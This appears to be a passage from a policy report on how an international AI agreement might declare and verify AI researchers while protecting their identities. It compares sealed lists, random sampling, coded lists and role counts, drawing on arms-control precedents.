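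The hash function could fail. Researchers found two different documents with the same hash in one older function, and a state that could do this deliberately might swap one entry for another. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, with each side choosing one it trusts, so that the commitment is sound if at least one function is. They know of no successful attack that recovers hidden text from hashes made with the functions the American standards agency recommends.

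A state could also cheat by entering someone twice, once as a researcher and once as an accountant, and opening whichever entry suited it. The map grid rules this out for sites, since each place has only one position. For people, the state might use a zero-knowledge proof, like those Perry and Zhukov propose for warheads, to show that no identity number appears twice.

With a list sealed this way, a thief who broke into the inspectorate would get the root and perhaps the entries inspectors had already opened. So would a technician working for a foreign government, or a journalist with a copy of the board's papers. Even under Article X of the draft AI treaty, the United States and China would not receive the name of a researcher from a third country if nobody had opened that researcher's entry.

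### Finding people who are missing

Inspectors can make two checks. They can draw entries from the list at random and ask to meet the people described, which would expose invented entries. A state might invent entries to hide that real specialists had left for a secret project. This check could never find someone the state had left off the list, so to find omissions inspectors have to start with people and check whether they are listed.

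They could arrive at a laboratory unannounced, choose people at random from those present, and ask the state to open each one's entry. If the state cannot produce an entry, that person is missing from the list. Suppose 5% of the covered staff are missing. Each person checked has a 95% chance of being on the list, so the chance that 60 people are all on it is 0.95 multiplied by itself 60 times:

chance of finding at least one missing person = 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

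To get that result, the inspectors have seen 60 names, or 3% of a list of 2,000. The next table gives the chance for other numbers of people.

| Share of covered staff missing | 20 people checked | 60 people checked | 300 people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18% | 45% | 95% |
| 5% | 64% | 95% | More than 99% |
| 10% | 88% | More than 99% | More than 99% |

The method works well only against a state that leaves out many people. To have a 95% chance of catching a state that omits 1% of its workforce, inspectors would have to see about 300 names. A secret team of 20 in a workforce of 2,000 would be 1%, and a careful violator would probably prefer a small team.

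The arithmetic also assumes that everyone in the sample should be on the list, but laboratories employ cooks, lawyers and salespeople too. If only half the people in the building do covered work, inspectors would have to stop about 120 people to check 60, and they would have to decide which of them did covered work. Someone might also be missing from the list because the state hired them the week before, so the agreement would need to set a deadline for adding new employees to an updated list.

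Someone has to choose the people at random, and each side has reasons to distrust the other's choice. UNIDIR's method for silos could solve this. Inspectors could number everyone who entered the building that morning and use a public source of random numbers to pick 60. The state could not then steer the inspectors towards well-rehearsed staff.

### What sealing cannot protect

Random checks at a declared laboratory cannot find a scientist whom the state keeps elsewhere, so the 95% figure applies only to people who might enter that laboratory. To find the others, inspectors need a tip from a whistleblower or an intelligence service, and acting on it would single someone out, as interview requests did in Iraq. If American officials gave North Korea the coordinates of a hidden site, they would also reveal what they knew, but a state can threaten a named scientist or move them to another city.

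People also lose their anonymity when inspectors check them. If inspectors drew 60 people a year from an unchanging list of 2,000 and kept all the names, after ten years they would have about 525 names, a quarter of the list, which a thief could steal. To avoid this, inspectors could open the entries at the laboratory, as they do with sensitive plans, and write down only each entry's position in the tree and whether it was correct. Those notes would be useless to an attacker.

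Position numbers would also let inspectors do some of what an open list allows. A year later, they could ask the state to open the old entry 1,417 again and produce the same person. If the state had moved 40 of its 2,000 specialists to a secret project in the meantime, there would be about a 70% chance that at least one of them was among the previous year's 60. But with a sealed list, inspectors cannot ask for a specialist they have never heard of. If they could read all 2,000 entries, they could decide for themselves whom to interview and might notice that the 40 shared a rare skill.

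Sealing the list also does not protect the copy that the home state keeps. A foreign intelligence service that could not steal the names from the inspectorate would try to steal them from the government, which would probably store the random numbers alongside the entries. The government could also pressure the people it had listed, as Iraq's did, and the inspectors would not know whom to ask about it.

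## Declaring fewer people, or roles instead of names

A sealed list keeps names from outsiders, but inspectors can't read it either. States could instead agree to declare less information, by listing fewer people or by describing them without naming them.

### How many people to declare

Estimates of how many people matter in frontier AI range from under 150 to about 70,000, with others at several hundred and about 5,000. A short list exposes fewer people, but they would be the hardest to replace, so each name is worth more to an attacker. The most important people are harder to pick out of a long list, though it exposes more people overall.

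List length also affects what inspectors can notice. In this invented example, each group includes the smaller ones, "several hundred" means 500, and everyone works in one country. Each year 2% of the people on any list drop out of sight for innocent reasons, such as retirement or illness. The state moves 50 people, spread evenly across the 5,000, to a secret project.

| People declared | Share who are among the top 150 | Drop out of sight in an ordinary year | Normal range | Drop out of sight with the secret project |
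|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100% | 3 | 0 to 6 | 4 or 5 |
| 500 | 30% | 10 | 4 to 16 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 3% | 100 | 80 to 120 | 150 |
| 70,000 | 0.2% | 1,400 | 1,330 to 1,470 | 1,450 |

The normal range covers about 95% of ordinary years if people leave independently of one another. Only the list of 5,000 gives a clear warning. The two shorter lists leave out most of the 50, and on the longest list the 50 are too few to stand out from the people who would have left anyway. A different rate of innocent departures would change the numbers, and a round of redundancies at one large company could cause a false alarm.

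Inspectors with a long list would do better than the table suggests if the list described each person's work, because fifty missing experts in the same technique would stand out even among 1,450. But an attacker who obtained the list could read the same details.

A state that knows who is covered can also recruit people just below the cutoff for the list. If the list names only 150 of 5,000 people, the state can choose 50 capable people from the other 4,850, and nobody on the list will be missing. If it names all 5,000, the state must either take people whose absence inspectors might notice or use people who have never worked at a leading company. The longer list makes cheating harder even if inspectors never catch anyone.

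A long list protects its most important members less if it gives each person's post and employer, because an attacker could use those details to pick out the top 150. Public papers that label some authors as core contributors would also help the attacker. Ten names picked at random from the list of 5,000 would include, on average, only 0.3 of the top 150, but an attacker would have no reason to pick at random unless the entries all looked alike. In that case, inspectors could not tell who has which skills.

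Hiding the leaders also does nothing to stop someone who hates the industry and would attack anyone in it. That person could choose any of the 5,000 people on a long list, most of whom have no guards. Negotiators who mainly fear a foreign state hunting for experts might therefore prefer a long list without details, while those who mainly fear violent individuals have reason to prefer a short one.

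Whatever length they choose, they have to turn it into a rule about who counts. Companies' own labels are a poor basis for one. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and colleagues counted the people credited on three prominent models or model families:

| Model or model family | "Core" contributors | All contributors | Core share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 85 | 287 | 30% |
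| Llama 3 (Meta) | 222 | 529 | 42% |
| Gemini (Google DeepMind) | 712 | 1,254 | 57% |

A rule covering "core contributors" would have exposed about eight times as many people at Google DeepMind as at OpenAI. Under such a rule, a company could also shorten its list by giving people a different label.

A rule based on the work itself would be harder to evade. It might cover everyone who develops methods for training models across scattered data centres. But the list would then reveal what each person on it worked on. A rule based on seniority would also reveal information over time, since anyone who compares two years' lists can see who has just become important.

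### Staff numbers in the Biological Weapons Convention

States already exchange role-level declarations under the Biological Weapons Convention. In 1986 its members agreed to share information about their biological activities to reduce suspicion. Their reports are due by 15 April each year and cover the previous calendar year, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Confidence Building Measures*.

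One form, reproduced in UNODA's *Guide to Participating in the Confidence-Building Measures of the Biological Weapons Convention* (2015), covers research on defence against biological weapons. For each main facility, the state gives the total number of staff, broken down into military and civilian, and separately into scientists, engineers, technicians, and administrative and support staff. It also lists the scientific disciplines represented and gives an approximate number of contractors. The state does not have to name anyone to answer these questions.

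The guide includes a completed form from Germany, covering the armed forces' microbiology institute in Munich in 2011. The institute had 65 staff, 41 military and 24 civilian. Of these, 21 were scientists, 38 were technicians and six were administrative and support staff. The scientists covered nine disciplines, including virology, immunology and epidemiology. Another government could compare this form with later ones and, if the institute had doubled in size or begun to hire engineers, ask why.

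Names still appear on the form because another question asks for the facility's publications over the previous year, with their authors. The German example lists several papers, some with ten or more authors. It does not mark which of them worked at the institute, but readers could probably find out from the papers. Drafters of a treaty that replaced names with roles would have to check whether any other document it required also revealed names.

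By default, only member states can read the forms, which are on a restricted website, but some governments choose to publish theirs. The guide also lets a state identify its contact official by office instead of by name. It presents this as a convenience when staff change often and does not mention safety.

The forms are a precedent for what states will disclose, but they offer little evidence about whether cheating would be detected. According to *BWC confidence building measures*, the members created the exchange because the treaty lacked a formal way to assess compliance. If the German institute had employed 80 people, no inspector would have checked its staff numbers. Members have been discussing stronger measures, and the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) lists compliance and verification among the subjects the group was to address.

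### Interviews without a list in the Chemical Weapons Convention

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states declare their chemical weapons production facilities, and inspectors check those declarations on site. The Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives inspectors the right to interview "any facility personnel", so they can choose whom to interview after they arrive, without having a list beforehand.

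The interviews take place in front of the state's representatives, who can object to a question as irrelevant. If the head of the inspection team insists that it is relevant, the team must put the question to the state in writing. In 2002 the Security Council demanded almost the opposite from Iraq, a full list of names and private interviews. A chemist questioned under the convention is less exposed to foreign governments, because the interview doesn't require a list to leave the country. But the state's representatives may hear every answer, so the chemist has no protection from the home state.

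The names the annex requires are those of inspectors. Every member state receives each proposed inspector's name, nationality and rank, along with a description of their professional experience, and can refuse any of them. Before an inspection, the state being inspected also learns which inspectors are coming.

Letting inspectors choose whom to interview when they arrive works best when forbidden work needs a recognisable site. Producing chemical weapons in quantity requires a plant, where inspectors can talk to the people who run it. But AI researchers can test new algorithms on clusters too small for inspectors to find reliably. If an agreement required only large data centres to be declared, inspectors might interview technicians every month without ever meeting the people who design the algorithms.

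### Code numbers instead of names

A list that gives each person a code number is a middle option between listing names and declaring only totals. Nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow have used such numbers for missiles. The US State Department's *Procedures Relating to Unique Identifiers*, an annex to the 1991 START treaty, defines a unique identifier as a "non-repeating alpha-numeric production number". The treaty applied these identifiers only to long-range missiles for mobile launchers, which are harder to track than missiles in fixed silos.

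Its successor, New START, extended the numbers to all long-range missiles and heavy bombers it covered. Under New START's *Annex on Inspection Activities*, each country marked its weapons using its own technology, gave the numbers to the other side, and could never change them. Inspectors could then check the number on a missile against the other country's declaration. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty*, the two countries extended the treaty in February 2021 for five years, until February 2026.

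The numbers also let each side follow a weapon from place to place. START's *Notification Protocol* required each country to report each change in its declared data within five days, including the date and location and, for mobile missiles, the identifier.

A personnel declaration could work in much the same way. A state might declare that number 0382 is a specialist in training data at laboratory A, and later report that 0382 moved to laboratory B on 3 March. Inspectors visiting laboratory B could ask to meet 0382. Only the home state would hold the key that connects the number to a name.

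Scientists are harder to track by number than missiles because they do not carry a permanent one. If the real scientist 0382 left for a secret project, the state could introduce someone else as 0382. Inspectors could prevent this by photographing people, but they would then hold a file of the scientists' faces. It would be safer to keep each photograph at the laboratory in a sealed envelope and open it on the next visit to check that the number still belongs to the same person.

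The other difference is that people have careers, and much of that history is public. Suppose a coded list of 5,000 people gives each person's employer, speciality and year of joining. With 20 employers, nine specialities and ten possible years, there are 1,800 combinations. If people are spread across them at random, the share who have a combination to themselves is:

(1 − 1/1,800)⁴⁹⁹⁹ ≈ 6%

If the list also gives each person's previous employer, again one of 20, there are 36,000 combinations and the share rises to about 87%. The true figure would be lower because researchers cluster at a few large companies. But anyone who had collected career histories from public sources could still match many of the numbers to people. Researchers at the Hoover Institution had already assembled such histories for 201 of the people credited on DeepSeek's papers.

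The record of moves that inspectors want from code numbers therefore also reveals who people are. A state could prevent this by issuing new numbers every year, but then inspectors could not follow anyone from one year to the next.

### When a role identifies a person

A role-level declaration can also identify people without giving a name or a number. If a company has one head of data, declaring that post identifies the person who holds it. The risk is greatest when a declaration divides people by several characteristics at once.

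The German form avoids this by giving the number of scientists and the list of disciplines, but not the number of scientists in each discipline. With 21 scientists in nine disciplines, and each scientist counted once, at least three disciplines must have had only one or two people, and a full breakdown would have come close to naming them.

Statistical offices deal with this problem by setting a minimum group size and merging any group below it. The next table shows what an invented AI laboratory with 60 covered staff might report without a minimum.

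| Speciality | Senior | Junior | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training new models | 3 | 14 | 17 |
| Improving models after training | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Training across scattered data centres | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Training data | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Chips and networks | 2 | 13 | 15 |
| All staff | 9 | 51 | 60 |

With a minimum of five people per figure, the laboratory could not publish six of the ten figures that combine a speciality with a rank. It could still publish the total for each speciality and, separately, the totals of nine senior and 51 junior staff. Inspectors would lose a little detail. If four senior people disappeared and four new graduates took their places, inspectors would see that only five senior staff were left, but would not know which specialities the four had come from.

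A minimum group size of ten removes much more information from the declaration. The laboratory could no longer publish the number of senior staff, and it would have to merge the six people who train models across scattered data centres with another group. Adding them to the chips and networks group would bring it to 21. If all six then left for a secret project and the laboratory hired six network engineers, the declaration would still show 21.

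Inspectors would be particularly interested in those six. Scher and colleagues would restrict research on decentralised training methods that could let someone develop superintelligence outside monitored facilities. People in small, unusual specialities are the easiest to identify, and they may also be the ones who most need monitoring under an agreement.

If the small group were left blank, a reader could still work out that it has six people by subtracting the other four groups from the total of 60. Changes over time can also identify people. If the group shrinks from six to five in the month when a researcher announces a new job, a reader can guess what that researcher used to do. Rounding every figure to the nearest five would hide that departure, but it would also hide a fall from seven to three, since both numbers round to five.

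The method works worst for small laboratories. If every reported group must have at least ten people, a laboratory with 12 specialists could not break down its total at all. Its government could combine it with other laboratories in a national total, but inspectors could not tell from that total which laboratories to visit.

### What each option lets inspectors do

The next table compares five ways of declaring the same workforce. It assumes that the state declares honestly, so inspectors would also need visits to check the declaration.

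| Option | Count staff | Choose whom to interview | Notice a disappearance | Trace a move to another project | Who holds the names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named list | Yes | Yes, by name and in advance | Yes | Yes, if updated | The home state, the inspectorate and any government that receives a copy |
| Sealed list | Yes | At random, or people they already know about or meet | Only among people they checked before | Only for people they checked before | The home state; inspectors see the entries it opens |
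| Coded list | Yes | Yes, by number and post | Yes, if they can check that the same person still has the number | Yes, between declared workplaces | The home state, which keeps the key |
| Role counts | Yes, by group | By post, once they reach the site | Only if the post stays empty | No | The employer, and the home state if it collects them |
| Facility only | Only by counting people on a visit | From the people present | No | No | The employer, and the home state if it collects them |

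The coded list comes closest to giving inspectors what a named list would. It would also reduce the damage from Article X of the draft AI treaty, which would send everything the inspectorate received to the United States and China. The two governments would get the numbers and posts but would have to work out the identities themselves. That might be easy for a large intelligence service, but it would be much harder for a small violent group.

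None of the five options would stop a home state from getting the names if it wanted them, but declaring role counts would not require the state to compile a central list, as Iraq had to. Each laboratory could report its totals and keep the names in its own personnel files. This would give some protection where the government has only loose control over private companies, but very little in a country like Saddam's Iraq, where the government controlled the laboratories.

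An agreement could also use different options for different people. It could name the heads of large AI companies, who are public figures anyway, and list their less well-known colleagues by code number or just count how many hold each role.

### Experts who leave for a secret project

The main objection to role counts is that they do not show who holds each post, so they can miss the transfer of skilled scientists to a secret project. A state could move the 20 best researchers out of the 60-person laboratory, replace them with 20 less capable ones and submit the same declaration as before.

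If few people have the necessary skills, the laboratory's published work might decline after it replaces experts, or inspectors might meet specialists who cannot explain the work they are supposed to be doing. But a ban on frontier research would make both signs harder to interpret, because laboratories would publish less anyway and people who had moved to permitted work would have no reason to keep up their old skills.

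A ban would also remove many of the posts. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier AI research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this speculative. If staff numbers fell in proportion, between 50 and 500 of the 5,000 technical staff at leading companies would still be in relevant posts. The other 4,500 or more would have no role to declare, and a secret project might recruit them. A named or coded list could be used to track these people after they left their posts, but role counts could not.

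### Releasing names after a challenge

A partial answer is to leave names out of the routine declaration but require the state to release some of them if inspectors have grounds for suspicion. Scher's catalogue of verification methods includes a similar arrangement for research. High-risk organisations would keep auditable records, such as meeting notes, code changes and records of computing, and give inspectors selected ones on request. He thinks this would be easier to accept than placing auditors inside a laboratory but would provide weaker evidence. Employers could keep a register of who had held each post and release names from it in the same way.

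The role counts would look normal, so the grounds would have to come from elsewhere. A whistleblower might report a secret team, or an intelligence service might find one. Inspectors might also test a new AI model and find it more capable than the declared research can explain. Scher suggests such tests but warns that they can only indicate a need for further investigation.

Inspectors could then ask who had held the six posts in scattered training over the past two years and where those people were now. If the group had turned over once, they would get about 12 names. Asking about the whole group also makes it less obvious whom the inspectors suspect. In Iraq, requests to interview individuals made this too obvious.

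Negotiators could adapt the challenge inspection procedure in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues to handle requests for names. Any member can request an inspection of a suspected site, and the Executive Council must approve it by consensus. The inspected state then has 24 hours to let inspectors in, and in the meantime officials from a member state may search people and vehicles leaving the site. Each state would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year. If requests for names had the same limit and each answer gave 12 names, a state would release at most 240 names a year.

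The consensus rule would be a serious weakness because the United States or China, as a Council member, could block a request for its own scientists' names. For searches of property and computers, Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, approve the warrant. A judge could apply the same test to every state, though a government that expected to cheat might reject any judge likely to rule against it.

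The agreement would also have to specify who could see the names after their release. Scher and colleagues point to a practice, often called the third-party rule, that they understand to be common among intelligence services. Under this rule, nobody may pass on shared information without the supplying service's permission. If the rule applied to names, inspectors could not send them to Washington or Beijing unless the home state agreed. This would conflict with Article X as drafted, so the treaty would need an exception.

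Even with good rules, the names might come too late. A state that expected a challenge could rewrite its records, unless it had committed to them in advance with a sealed list. It could use the 24 hours to bring people back from the secret project or rehearse their answers. If everyone on the secret team had left declared posts years earlier, the records might not show where they were now.

States may also be reluctant to make challenges. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a member to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in another member state, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no member had demanded one by June 2026. The threat of a challenge may have deterred some violations, but governments may also have been unwilling to formally accuse another state or afraid of being challenged in return. The same concerns could discourage them from asking for scientists'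 names.
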